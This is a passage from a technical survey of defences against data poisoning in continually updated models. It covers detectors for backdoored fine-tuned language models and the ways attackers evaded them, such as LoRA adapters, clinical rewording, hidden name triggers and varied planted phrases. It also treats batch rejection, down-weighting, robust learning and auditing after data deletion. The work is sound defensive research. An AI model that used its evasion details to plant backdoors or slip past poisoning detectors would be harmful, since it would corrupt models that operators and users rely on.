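$$r^*=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A)\,\sigma\sqrt2}{c}$$

Here A is the required AUROC, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ is the standard deviation of the scores and c is the rise in score per unit of harmful share. With the published values of σ = 0.59 and c = 25, an AUROC of 0.95 requires a harmful share of 5.5%, not the 0.3% that Parekh states. The formula also assumes the score rises in proportion to the harmful share, but the measured separation was almost the same at 1% and 20%.

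The 1% result covers only the smallest of four models. At 5% contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four. It was about 0.82 for the fourth, SmolLM2, because its scores varied much more after clean fine-tuning. None of the models had more than 3 billion parameters.

Parekh tested two harmless changes, fine-tuning on a legal persona and on random tokens. Neither raised the score above its clean range, which suggests the method doesn't react to every change. But two examples are few compared with the topics a stream of updates might bring.

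The method also withstood some attempts to evade it. Rewriting the harmful advice in clinical language left the AUROC at 1.000, and adding noise to the parameter updates lowered it only to between 0.95 and 0.98. Fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this strategy self-defeating because such an adapter also limits the harm the attacker can implant. But many developers use LoRA anyway, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments the German backdoor lasted better with LoRA than with full training.

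A hidden trigger may be a bigger problem. The medical advice affected the model without one, so ordinary health questions could reveal the effect. In Clarke and colleagues' backdoored model, internal activity shifted strongly only when the prompt contained the name Michael, so thirty prompts without that name might show almost nothing.

### Searching for a poisoned task

An operator may not know which subject an attacker has targeted. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, search for it by comparing the original and fine-tuned models' outputs. The attacker they consider adds examples of one task, such as writing short verses, and puts a chosen word or sentence in every answer. The fine-tuned model then tends to include that word or sentence whenever it performs the task, without any other trigger.

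The search starts with 141 possible tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The original model writes a short continuation of every prompt, and both models then compute their probabilities for each next token in that text. The program averages the differences between the two models' probabilities for each task and selects the three tasks with the largest averages. For each one, it samples 90 answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that recur in the new model's answers but never appear in the original's. It raises an alarm if one of them occurs in at least 60% of the new model's answers.

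Sun and colleagues poisoned 216 models, 108 based on Llama 3.1 and 108 on Qwen2.5. They trained each model on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method correctly reported the poisoned task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models.

Many of the misses were attacks that hadn't worked well. Only 53 of the Llama attacks put the chosen content in at least 60% of the answers, and the method found the right task for 45 of those. The method works best against attacks with an obvious effect, whereas CANARY is meant to detect poison before the effect is visible.

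The false-alarm tests were the most thorough of any in this group. The method flagged one of 30 clean models and, depending on the random seed used to sample the answers, one or two of another 48 that were each fine-tuned on a different task. The false alarms usually came from harmless wording that a model had picked up from its training data, such as "make sure" in summaries of conversations. When the method checked all 141 tasks instead of three, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task was another chance for a false alarm.

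Sun and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned task from internal activations. When they compared hidden states with those of the original model, the poisoned task ranked among the top three for only 25 of the Llama models, compared with 73 when they used output probabilities. This doesn't directly contradict Parekh's results, because Sun and colleagues compared raw activations across many tasks, while Parekh filtered the activations and used prompts from a known subject.

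When Sun and colleagues instead compared the activations with those of clean fine-tuned models, the right task was among the top three in all 108 cases. But in a smaller test with three tasks, a similar activation measure ranked the task first both in the poisoned model and in a clean model trained on the same task. The measure could therefore be used to identify the training task, but not to tell whether the data were poisoned.

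An attacker who knows the method can vary the wording of the planted content. This variation weakened each of 12 such attacks, and the method caught the two that still succeeded. But an earlier attack that alternated between five names for the same thing succeeded without raising an alarm. The method also depends on the wording of its own prompts. When Sun and colleagues rephrased the instructions, the number of correct reports for Llama fell from 55 to 34.

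All these tests compare an original model with one fine-tuned version of it. In a stream, the operator would again have to choose between a fixed and a moving reference. If the original model stays the reference, harmless changes accumulate and can hide the poisoned task, as Sun and colleagues' results illustrate. Among 12 poisoned models, raising the number of clean training tasks from 20 to 40 or 100 reduced the number of correct reports from eight to at most two. Examining the top ten tasks instead of the top three restored all eight, but more than tripled the computation needed to generate answers.

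### Clean updates and false alarms

The tests differ in how closely they resemble a stream of updates:

| Detector | Clean cases tested | Changes of topic | Attacker who tried to evade it | Sequence of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 datasets | Yes, between datasets | Yes | No |
| CUSUM (Hu and colleagues) | Trajectories, not whole updates | No | Partly, by limiting prediction errors | No |
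| Pawlak and colleagues | 45 tasks | Yes, new image classes | No | Yes, with a separate decision for each task |
| CANARY (Parekh) | Several runs, number not given | Two harmless changes | Yes | No |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | 78 models | Yes, including 48 different tasks | Yes | No |

A few dozen clean cases are too few to establish the false-alarm rate for a pipeline with frequent updates. One alarm in 30 clean models is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. For a model updated every five hours, or about 34 times a week, that range runs from one false alarm in about seven months to about six a week. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the operator would need about 300 clean updates without an alarm.

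If poisoning is rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one update in 1,000 is poisoned, and a test catches 80% of poisoned updates and flags one clean update in 45, as Pawlak and colleagues' test did at its highest threshold. Only about one alarm in 29 would be real.

An operator could feed any of these scores into CUSUM to detect small shifts that persist across updates, but the threshold would depend on how much the score varies between clean updates. Each update gives only one value of the score, however many records it contains. An operator with archived checkpoints and trusted batches could collect more values by rerunning the test on past updates.

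## Rejecting or down-weighting a suspicious batch

An alarm protects the model only if the operator responds to it. The simplest response is to leave the batch out, as the crash-data pipeline did. Cao and Wang also propose letting a suspicious batch change the model, but less than an ordinary batch would.

### What each response does to the estimate

Rejection leaves the estimate and the stored totals unchanged when the test statistic exceeds the threshold.

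Weighting has no threshold. The program converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability that a clean batch would produce a statistic at least as large. This becomes the batch's weight, γ. The program fills the remaining 1 − γ with outcomes that the current model predicts for the same records. In linear regression, if the batches have the same mix of covariates, the new estimate is

$$\tilde\beta_t=\tilde\beta_{t-1}+\frac{n_t}{N_t}\,\gamma_t\,(\hat\beta_t-\tilde\beta_{t-1})$$

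where β̂_t is the estimate from the new batch alone and N_t is the total number of records so far.

In the laboratory example, with a running average of 50 after 5,000 readings and rejection at the 5% level, a new batch of 100 readings shifts the average as follows:

| Average of the new batch | Weight | Shift under rejection | Shift under weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.75 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
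| 51 | 0.32 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 51.9 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 53 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.0002 |

An attacker with a single batch can shift the average by at most 0.007 under weighting, about a sixth of the maximum under rejection.

However, clean batches lose influence too. Their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average weight is one half. This matters most when the model already contains an error, because the batches that would correct it fit the model worst and so get the lowest weights. Suppose the running average is slightly too high, and clean data then make the stream ten times as long. The ordinary update leaves a tenth of the error, while the weighted update leaves about two thirds.

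### Abrupt and gradual changes in simulation

Cao and Wang tested both procedures on simulated streams of 100,000 records, using a model with four coefficients at the 25% expectile level. The table gives the mean squared error of the intercept, multiplied by 100, when a tenth of the batches were abnormal and each batch had 200 records. The oracle was given the identities of the abnormal batches.

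| Method | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors, spread varying with the covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0.161 | 0.187 | 0.247 |
| Rejection | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.177 |
| Weighting | 0.013 | 0.091 | 0.310 |
| Oracle | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.111 |

With normal errors, rejection matched the oracle, but the abnormal batches were easy to detect. The formula printed for those batches would make one coefficient fall from 2 to −0.4, yet the reported errors fit a smaller change. Without screening, every coefficient was off by about 0.04, the error expected if each coefficient had shifted by about 0.4 in a tenth of the data. Even with a shift of that size, a 5% test would flag more than 99% of abnormal batches, given 200 records per batch and an exactly known reference.

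Gradual drift is harder to detect. In another simulation, the coefficients stayed at their normal values for the first half of the stream, moved steadily until each was 0.4 away at the three-quarter point, and then returned. A program that accepted everything would end up about 0.1 off, a squared error of 1.0 in the units of the table. Both procedures did much better on the intercept:

| Records per batch | Rejection | Weighting |
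|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.015 |

Weighting had a large advantage over rejection with small batches and none with batches of 1,000 or more. Cao and Wang attribute the difference to rejection's reliance on a clear signal, but the choice of reference may also matter. Weighting compares each batch with the running estimate, while rejection compares it with the first batch, which had only 200 records in the smallest setting. Larger batches improve both the signal and the reference, so the simulation can't separate the two explanations. Testing rejection with a larger fixed reference would help settle the question.

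The simulation also measured the error against the original coefficients, so it treated drift as contamination. If the drift were a real and lasting change, a low error by this measure would mean the model was out of date. Cao and Wang acknowledge that their framework assumes a single fixed set of coefficients.

### Heavy tails and the robust loss

The simulations drew heavy-tailed errors from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution. When the spread of the errors also varied with the covariates, weighting estimated the intercept less accurately than no screening. Both procedures did worse than no screening on one slope, where the squared error was 0.257 with rejection, 0.425 with weighting and 0.216 without screening.

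A likely cause is that clean batches no longer err evenly in both directions. The 25% level gives more weight to errors below the line, and a few extreme records can dominate a small batch. A test that penalises clean batches more often on one side than the other adds its own bias. Weighting is more prone to this bias because it changes the influence of every batch.

Larger batches helped rejection more than weighting. In a harder version of the same setting, the first 30% of the stream, apart from the reference batch, was abnormal. Increasing the batch size from 200 to 2,000 records reduced the intercept's squared error from 0.828 to 0.170 for rejection, matching the oracle's error, and from 0.526 to 0.353 for weighting.

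With 30% of the batches abnormal, the Huber loss lowered the errors of most coefficients but not the intercept. Cao and Wang state that it brought every squared error below 0.01 in the test with random outliers described earlier, but their table contains exceptions. When the errors were normal and their spread varied with the covariates, robust rejection had a squared error of 0.021 for one slope after 50 batches and 0.020 after 500, while the error with the ordinary loss fell from 0.019 to 0.007.

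Fitting with the Huber loss can bias the line, producing an error that does not shrink as data accumulate. The loss limits the effect of large errors on both sides of the line, but at the 25% level the errors are not balanced around it, so the fitted line can differ from the one the operator wants. This bias would disappear at the 50% level with symmetric errors.

### When deviations do not cancel

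Cao and Wang give a formula for the bias that remains after weighting. If batch t follows coefficients that differ from the normal ones by η_t, the final estimate is off by about

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t\,\gamma_t\,\eta_t$$

Deviations in opposite directions can cancel. If the coefficient is 0.1 too high at some hospitals and 0.1 too low at an equal number, the combined estimate may be nearly right. An attacker who wants to shrink the seat belt coefficient pushes it in the same direction every time, so those deviations don't cancel.

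The formula also understates the effect of a persistent push, because it assumes that earlier errors in the estimate are negligible. The program fills each batch with predictions from the current estimate, and these predictions repeat any error that the estimate already contains. Suppose 100 clean batches come first, and every later batch is shifted by η and gets a weight of one half. The update rule then gives:

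| Shifted batches so far | Bias according to the formula | Bias from the update rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.38η | 0.50η |
| 9,900 | 0.50η | 0.90η |

Down-weighting lowers the final bias only if abnormal batches get less weight than clean ones. If 30% of the batches are shifted and all batches get the same weight, the estimate ends up 30% of the way to the attacker's value, as it would without weighting. If every batch is shifted, the estimate eventually moves all the way to that value.

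The same limit applies to an attacker who adapts to the rule. If an attacker controls 5% of the laboratory's batches and always places them 0.75 above the running average, where they have the most effect under weighting, the average eventually settles about 0.10 too high. Under rejection with an exactly known, fixed reference, the attacker would do best placing batches just below the threshold, and the final shift would also be about 0.10. Weighting makes the attack take a very long time, and for the same reason it also slows recovery.

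### Does the information matrix overstate certainty?

A rejected batch adds nothing to the accumulated information matrix, which determines the standard errors. A down-weighted batch adds as much as a fully weighted one, however low its weight, because the program counts its own predictions as observed outcomes. These predictions lie exactly on the current fitted line, so they make the estimates look more precise without adding evidence.

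Cao and Wang report errors but not the coverage of confidence intervals, which can be roughly estimated from their results. In the easy case, squared errors under weighting were about 1.5 times the oracle's. The oracle used 90,000 records, while the matrix included all 100,000. The true standard errors would therefore be about 1.3 times the reported ones, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 87% of the time. The published update rule implies squared errors several times the oracle's after 500 batches, so the simulation program may have handled the predictions differently.

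An attacker could use this weakness to stop the model from learning. Suppose 900 obviously abnormal batches arrive after 100 clean ones. Rejecting them leaves the model unchanged. Down-weighting them barely moves the estimate, but the matrix now includes all 1,000 batches at full weight, so the next clean batch has only about a tenth of its normal influence. The operator can prevent this by adding only the fraction γ of each batch to the matrix.

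### False alarms and quarantine

On average, false alarms do little harm. A test that rejects a random 5% of clean batches increases the standard errors by under 3%. Even a false-alarm rate of 31%, the figure derived earlier for an uncorrected score test, would increase them by only about 20%.

Rejection does much more harm if the rejected batches come from the same people. Cao and Wang applied their methods to voice recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease, using voice features to predict a clinical severity score. The first batch pooled everyone's first ten days, and each later batch came from one patient, so rejecting a batch removed that patient's remaining training data. Both procedures predicted later scores better than the unscreened model did, and rejection did best over longer periods. But the evaluation pooled all patients, so the average could improve while predictions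 for the rejected patients got worse.

Accepting unusual honest data may not help the group that supplied it much either. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 1.0 in most hospitals and 0.6 in a group of hospitals that supplies 5% of the records. Accepting the group's batches gives a combined estimate of 0.98, which is 0.38 too high for that group's patients. The model needs a separate coefficient for the group, which the operator can't estimate after deleting the group's data.

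An attacker can also cause honest data to be discarded. In the laboratory example, raising five of a batch's 100 readings by 60 each raises the batch average by 3. If the operator uses a fixed, known standard deviation, the test rejects such a batch 85% of the time, discarding the 95 honest readings along with the five altered ones. Capping individual readings before the test would preserve more of the honest data.

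A safer response to an alarm is to quarantine the batch. The operator leaves the model unchanged and stores the batch separately for a limited time, with its source and test result. Someone can then check the records, ask the supplier whether equipment has changed, or compare the batch with others from the same source. If the batch turns out to be legitimate, the operator can add it to a linear regression later and get the same estimate as if it had been added on time. With a neural network, adding the batch late can change the result because the order of training matters.

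Quarantine requires keeping raw personal data for longer, which may conflict with the reasons for deleting it. It also takes staff time. With 34 updates a week and a 5% false-alarm rate, staff would have to review nearly two false alarms a week. An attacker could trigger many more alarms by sending obviously bad batches, and a hurried reviewer might then approve a subtly bad one.

### Learning from untrusted batches

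Some methods limit the damage even if the operator doesn't identify every bad batch. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider a phone keyboard that learns which words people use. Each user supplies a batch of n words, and a fraction ε of the users are hostile. The hostile users can choose their words after seeing everyone else's.

The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated word probabilities. Honest users may differ from the overall distribution by up to η on this measure. With enough batches, Qiao and Valiant achieve an error proportional to

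$$\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

The second term is small because word frequencies in an honest batch vary by about 1/√n. Hostile batches within this range are hard to recognise, but each has only a small effect. Batches outside it differ noticeably from the majority.

Qiao and Valiant also prove that no method can guarantee an error below 2η + ε/√(2n), even with unlimited data. This limit is 0.0007 if 10% of users are hostile (ε = 0.1), each batch has 10,000 words (n = 10,000) and honest users don't vary (η = 0). *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) shows that if the same hostile words are scattered through data with no record of who supplied them, no method can guarantee an error below 0.1. Knowing the source of each record is therefore very valuable. However, if honest users vary by only 0.01, the limit rises to about 0.02, and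 most of that comes from honest variation rather than the attacker. The guarantee also no longer applies if an attacker can add a few records to every batch, because every batch then counts as hostile.

The first general algorithm was impractical because its running time grew exponentially with the number of different words, and its proof covered only cases where fewer than 1 in 900 batches were hostile. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast method and proved that it works when up to 40% of batches are hostile. For a group of words, their program finds the share of each batch's words that belong to the group, then takes the median across all batches. Batches far from the median get a corruption score equal to their squared distance from it, and the rest get zero. If the total score is too high, the program deletes batches at random, choosing those with high scores more often. Each deleted batch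 has at least a 95% chance of being hostile.

The proven bound is loose, at about 0.15 with 10% hostile users and 10,000 words per user. In simulations, however, the method was nearly as accurate as an oracle, even when 49% of the batches were hostile.

Later work extends these guarantees. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) covers other distributions and binary classification, and *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) achieves a similar error rate while keeping each person's data private. For regression, *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (2023) still left corrupted batches to future work. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) covers settings where honest batches may be a minority. Its method returns a list of possible coefficients, so the operator needs some trusted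 data to choose among them.

In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) study a model with d parameters and a collection of datasets with n records each, some of them corrupted. They show that several common defences, including score-based detection of outlying datasets, can have a worst-case contamination error of about ε√(d/n). The theoretical limit is ε/√n, so the gap can grow with the number of parameters, and with 100 parameters the error can be ten times the limit.

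The extra error arises because an estimate of d parameters from an honest dataset is typically off by about √(d/n), spread over many directions. An attacker can make the estimate from every bad dataset off by the same distance in a single direction, and no bad dataset will look unusual by itself. Tian and colleagues nearly reach the limit with filtering, which looks for directions in which the datasets' gradients vary too much as a group and reduces the influence of the datasets responsible. They also estimate separate parameters for each honest dataset, as the unusual hospitals in the earlier example needed.

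These methods compare many batches with one another, so an operator using them on a stream would have to keep information about each batch separately, not just one running total.

### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

Bose and colleagues prove a guarantee against the dynamic attacker described at the start, who poisons each record with a fixed probability. The guarantee applies to a model that updates after every record and keeps no history. The operator limits how extreme a record can be.

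To bound the attacker's long-run average success, the program looks for a function λ of the parameters and a number c such that

$$E[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\le c$$

for every current parameter value θ and every permitted poisoned record. Here θ' is the parameter value after the update and ℓ measures the damage. When these inequalities are added up over a long stream, the λ terms cancel except at the start and end. The average damage therefore can't exceed c, whatever strategy the attacker uses. The program searches over quadratic functions λ for the smallest c it can prove.

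In the simplest case, the model is a moving average, 5% of the records are poisoned, and no poisoned record can be more than three standard deviations from the true average. The long-run average of the estimate is then off by at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations. To enforce the three-standard-deviation limit, the operator must already know roughly where the true average is.

Bose and colleagues also calculated certificates for linear classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. On three image datasets, the attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. They used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. They applied the same approach to a simple reward model, which scores chatbot answers for helpfulness or correctness, and found that poorly chosen settings left it much more vulnerable.

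The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who inserts all the poison in one short period, because the poisoning probability must stay constant. It also doesn't cover the training of deep networks; the reward model was a linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

### Which attacks a continual learner can survive

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model that learns from a sequence of tasks can still converge to the right answer. They consider updates that fit the newest task while penalising movement away from the previous parameters. The streamed regression update has the same form, with the accumulated information matrix setting the penalty. The results depend on how often the attacker acts and whether the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise:

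| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Type of poison | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Shift | None |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Shift or noise | None |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Shift or noise | Error shrinks to zero with a check on consecutive tasks |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Error shrinks to zero without detection |

The first row describes a patient attacker who repeatedly makes small changes in the same direction. Hu and Duan explain that such changes are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones, so a penalty that blocks the attack also blocks legitimate learning. The damage may still be limited. Qiao and Valiant's bound never reaches zero when a constant share of batches is hostile, but it can be very small.

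When attacks are occasional, the operator has to decide which task caused a sudden change in the parameters. A large change may come from a poisoned task, or from a clean task that corrects earlier damage. Hu and Duan compute a score from the last two updates that removes the influence of everything before them. If the score is too high, the program discards both tasks, one of which may be honest, and restores the model from before them.

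In linear regression with poisoned outcomes, the remaining squared error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total. The proof assumes almost nothing about the noise, so its threshold is very lenient. For 1,000 tasks and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold is about 140 times the typical clean score. The proof relies on later clean tasks to dilute any attack that scores below the threshold, so the model could be badly wrong until then.

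In their experiments, Hu and Duan used a more practical rule, which raises an alarm when the score is well above its recent average. They split two image datasets into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten, and the rule detected every attack on both. For one dataset, they trained only the last layer of a pretrained model. Accuracy there stayed stable enough to hide the attacks, but the score rose sharply. The method stores matrices whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a large network would need a cruder approximation.

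When almost every task is poisoned, discarding tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. For noise without a shift, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty separately for different directions in the parameters. Noise does the most damage in directions where the inputs vary little, because the data there contain little information about the right answer. The adjusted penalty makes the model less sensitive in those directions. This helps against an attacker who wants to slow learning down, but one who wants to move a particular coefficient would use a shift.

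iCaRL, which trains on saved old examples along with each new task, resisted occasional shifts better than a standard penalty method without the new defence. But it did significantly worse than the penalty methods under frequent noise attacks.

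## Auditing earlier batches after the raw data is gone

The operator of a disease registry may learn in June that someone tampered with the data a hospital supplied in January. By then, the pipeline has absorbed the January batch and deleted its records. Whether the operator can still test that batch, or take it out of the model, depends on what the pipeline saved:

| What the operator kept | Retest one old batch | Remove it from the model | Look for a newly discovered trigger |
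|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals only | No | No | No |
| Sums for each batch, or every past state of the totals | Yes, with the same regression | Yes, exactly in linear regression | No |
| Model checkpoints | Partly, from how the model changed | Only by losing later updates too | Yes, if the model responds to it |
| A random sample of records | Roughly | No | Yes, if the sample contains it |
| Hashes | If the supplier sends the batch again | If the supplier sends the batch again | If the supplier sends the batch again |

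### Running totals cannot single out a batch

Suppose three batches of 100 readings arrive, measured in standard deviations from the reference average. The running total is 300 readings with a sum of 60 whether the batches average 0, 0 and 0.6 or all three average 0.2. Almost any test would have caught the 0.6 batch on arrival, because its average is six standard errors from the reference. Afterwards, the operator can see only that the overall average is 0.2.

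Storing the sum of squares hardly helps. The extra spread between uneven batches raises the sum, but slightly noisier readings would raise it by the same amount. The expected sum is the same for uneven batches with a within-batch variance of 1 and even batches with a within-batch variance of 1.08. Even if the operator knew the within-batch variance was 1, the uneven batches would raise the sum by only about one standard error.

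No later test of these totals can identify the bad batch, because adding the same batches in a different order gives the same result. Even an operator who knew that exactly one of the three batches was bad would have to guess which one.

The operator could subtract the bad batch if someone supplied its records again. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) describes a program that handles a series of deletion requests by updating stored averages and covariances, but the program still has to read the records it removes.

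### Sums for each batch

In linear regression, the stored totals are the record count n, X'X, X'y and y'y. If the operator saves these totals after every update, subtracting each saved set from the next recovers the sums for the batch in between. In the earlier example with two batches of three records, the final totals were 6, 12, 34, 30, 80 and 194. Subtracting the first batch's 3, 3, 5, 9, 14 and 41 leaves the second batch's sums of 3, 9, 29, 21, 66 and 153.

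With these sums, the operator can calculate the batch's score and its sum of squared errors at any coefficients β, including a reference that didn't exist when the batch arrived:

$$U_t(\beta)=X_t^\top y_t-X_t^\top X_t\,\beta$$

$$\text{RSS}_t(\beta)=y_t^\top y_t-2\beta^\top X_t^\top y_t+\beta^\top X_t^\top X_t\,\beta$$

For the line y = 1 + 2x, the second batch's errors sum to 0 and their squares sum to 2. The original records would give the same totals.

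A model with five coefficients requires storing 22 numbers per batch: 15 for X'X, five for X'y, one for y'y and one for the count. At eight bytes each, the numbers for 10,000 batches take up less than two megabytes. A model with 2,500 coefficients needs about 25 megabytes per batch, or about 250 gigabytes for 10,000 batches.

A later retest can be more powerful than the original test because the reference has grown. In the laboratory example, a batch of 100 readings with a true average of 53 had a 56% chance of being flagged when the reference also had 100 readings. With 10,000 trusted readings, the chance is about 85%. Before retesting, the operator should subtract the suspicious batch from the reference, which is easy if each batch's sums were stored separately.

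The operator can also pool all the batches from one source. Suppose a hospital supplied 20 batches of 100 readings, each with a true average of 51 instead of the reference value of 50. A 5% test flags each batch only 17% of the time. The average of all 2,000 readings would typically be 4.5 standard errors above the reference, so the same test would detect the shift over 99% of the time. Pooling requires a log of which source supplied each batch.

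Cao and Wang estimate the variance of the score from the squared contributions of individual records, which allows the noise to vary with the covariates. The 22 stored sums don't contain that information, so the retest has to assume constant noise. In ordinary linear regression, the operator could repeat the more general test at any reference by storing 120 sums per batch instead.

### Removing a batch exactly

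The operator can remove a batch from a linear regression by subtracting the batch's sums from the current totals and solving for the coefficients again. This gives the same coefficients as refitting the model to all the other records. If only 25 of the batch's 10,000 records were poisoned, the subtraction also removes the 9,975 clean ones. Keeping separate sums for each source within a batch would reduce this loss.

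Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, tested exact removal in image classifiers whose final layer is a linear regression on fixed features. The program set the regression's penalty automatically and labelled some of its own training images. Across 2,400 deletion requests, subtracting the deleted records gave the same model as retraining, apart from rounding. After 1,000 consecutive deletions from a single regression, the accumulated rounding error was below one part in a billion.

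Exactness lowers accuracy. With hand-designed features, the classifier was right only 49% of the time on a standard set of small images. Using features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but subtraction can't remove anything the pretrained network learned.

The automatic choices are the difficult part, because removing a record can change which penalty the program selects or how it labels an image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how far a deletion can move the model and recheck only the choices that a move of that size could change. A batch screen has the same problem if it compares each batch with the running estimate. Removing a bad January batch changes the estimate that the program used to judge February's batches, so it may have wrongly accepted or rejected some of them. An operator could recheck those decisions if they had also kept the sums of rejected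 batches, or avoid the problem by comparing every batch with a fixed reference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a program must store roughly d² numbers, where d is the number of features, to give the exact answer for every possible single deletion. So no summary that does this can be much smaller than X'X.

*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) applies subtraction to more flexible models. Its program sorts similar inputs into bins and stores counts and sums of a base model's errors in each bin. To delete a record, the program subtracts that record's contribution from these totals. In the version that removes whole records, the program builds the bins and the base model from a small random subset of the records, and must rebuild them if a record in that subset is deleted. It can keep several copies built from different subsets,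 so that usually at least one doesn't need rebuilding.

This works better for removing single records than whole batches. According to the paper, if three copies are each built from 0.5% of the data, the chance of losing all three exceeds 1% only after more than 1,300 simultaneous deletions, but its formula gives about 49. Removing 250 poisoned records would have a 36% chance of invalidating all three copies, and rebuilding them would require the raw data.

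Tavory and colleagues compare their method with SISA, which trains a separate model on each part of the data and combines the predictions. Deleting a record normally means retraining one of those models on its remaining records. But if each batch had its own model, the operator could remove a batch by deleting its model, without needing any records. A model trained on one small batch may perform poorly, however.

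### What becomes approximate in other regressions

In logistic regression, the streamed update stores the estimate β̃ and the accumulated information matrix J̃. Subtracting successive matrices gives the batch's own matrix, J_b, at the estimate of that time. The update equation also gives the batch's score at the same point:

$$U_b(\tilde\beta_b)=\tilde J_{b-1}(\tilde\beta_b-\tilde\beta_{b-1})$$

To test the batch against a different reference β*, the operator has to extrapolate:

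$$U_b(\beta^*)\approx U_b(\tilde\beta_b)-J_b(\tilde\beta_b)\,(\beta^*-\tilde\beta_b)$$

In the earlier example, 30 of the first 100 records were positive and 50 of the next 100 were. The streamed estimate was 40.4%, and the recovered score for the second batch is 9.6. Against a reference of 30%, the second batch has 20 more positives than expected, and the extrapolation gives 20.6. Against a reference of 10%, it has 40 more than expected, but the extrapolation gives 53. The retest is therefore reliable only if the new reference is fairly close to the old estimate.

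Removal works similarly. Subtracting the first batch from this example gives 50.2%, whereas the second batch alone would give 50%. In a longer stream, some error also remains in the matrices of later batches, because the program calculated them at estimates the bad batch had already shifted.

The crash pipeline of Luo and colleagues also stores the accumulated variance of the score, so its past states would give the variance that the batch test needs, again at the old estimate. Cao and Wang's pipeline doesn't carry this variance forward. Its update also calculates a batch's weights at the previous estimate but stores them at the new one, so even the batch's original score can be recovered only approximately.

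### Why the sums cannot reveal a new trigger

Statisticians call a summary sufficient for a model's parameters if the full records contain no further information about them. For linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the summary made up of n, X'X, X'y and y'y is sufficient. This does not guarantee that the summary can answer questions outside the regression.

Suppose each crash record includes a free-text note that the regression doesn't use. An attacker adds a strange phrase to 25 of the notes, and the operator later trains a language model on all the notes. The phrase doesn't change the regression's sums, so no calculation from those sums could detect it.

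The sums can miss a trigger even if the regression includes every part of it. The table compares two sets of four records. Each record has three yes-or-no features, and all the records have the same outcome. A 1 means the feature is present.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111, 100, 010, 001 |
| Records with any given feature | 2 | 2 |
| Records with any given pair of features | 1 | 1 |
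| Records with all three features | 0 | 1 |

X'X counts only single features and pairs, so it is identical for the two sets, as are X'y and y'y. A trigger made of all three features appears in a quarter of the second set and never in the first. An operator could have tracked this combination with one extra count, but only by choosing it before the records were deleted.

### Archived checkpoints

As with a trial update, the difference between successive checkpoints gives a batch's average gradient if the program makes one ordinary gradient step per batch. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) uses this relationship to test whether a particular record was in a batch. The paper notes that the relationship does not hold if the training method combines several updates or keeps a memory of past gradients, as most methods for training language models do.

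An operator can run checkpoints on new inputs, which is an advantage over stored sums. If someone discovers a trigger, the operator can test it on old versions of the model to find out when they began to respond. A model updated every five hours, like the coding model described earlier, produces nearly 1,800 checkpoints a year. If the response persists once it appears, the operator can find the first affected version among these in 11 tests by halving the range each time. The operator could also apply the comparison methods for fine-tuned models to any pair of neighbouring checkpoints.

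The first affected checkpoint doesn't necessarily identify the poisoned batch. The experiments with German answers suggest that a backdoor might form only when the model trains on clean data alongside the poison. In that case, the checkpoint would show when the backdoor formed, but the poison might have arrived much earlier.

Going back to a clean checkpoint removes the poison, but also everything the model has learned since. The operator can't replay the later batches without their records. Adding the later parameter changes to the old checkpoint would not exactly reproduce training without the poison, because the program calculated those changes on the poisoned model.

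Storage limits how many checkpoints a pipeline can keep. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so saving one at every update, with an update every five hours, would take about 28 terabytes a year. If the pipeline trains only a small set of LoRA weights, it can save just those.

### Keeping a random sample

An operator who can't keep every record may be able to keep a few. Suppose a million records arrive and 250 of them are poisoned:

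| Records kept at random | Poisoned records expected in the sample | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 71% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 99% | 96% |

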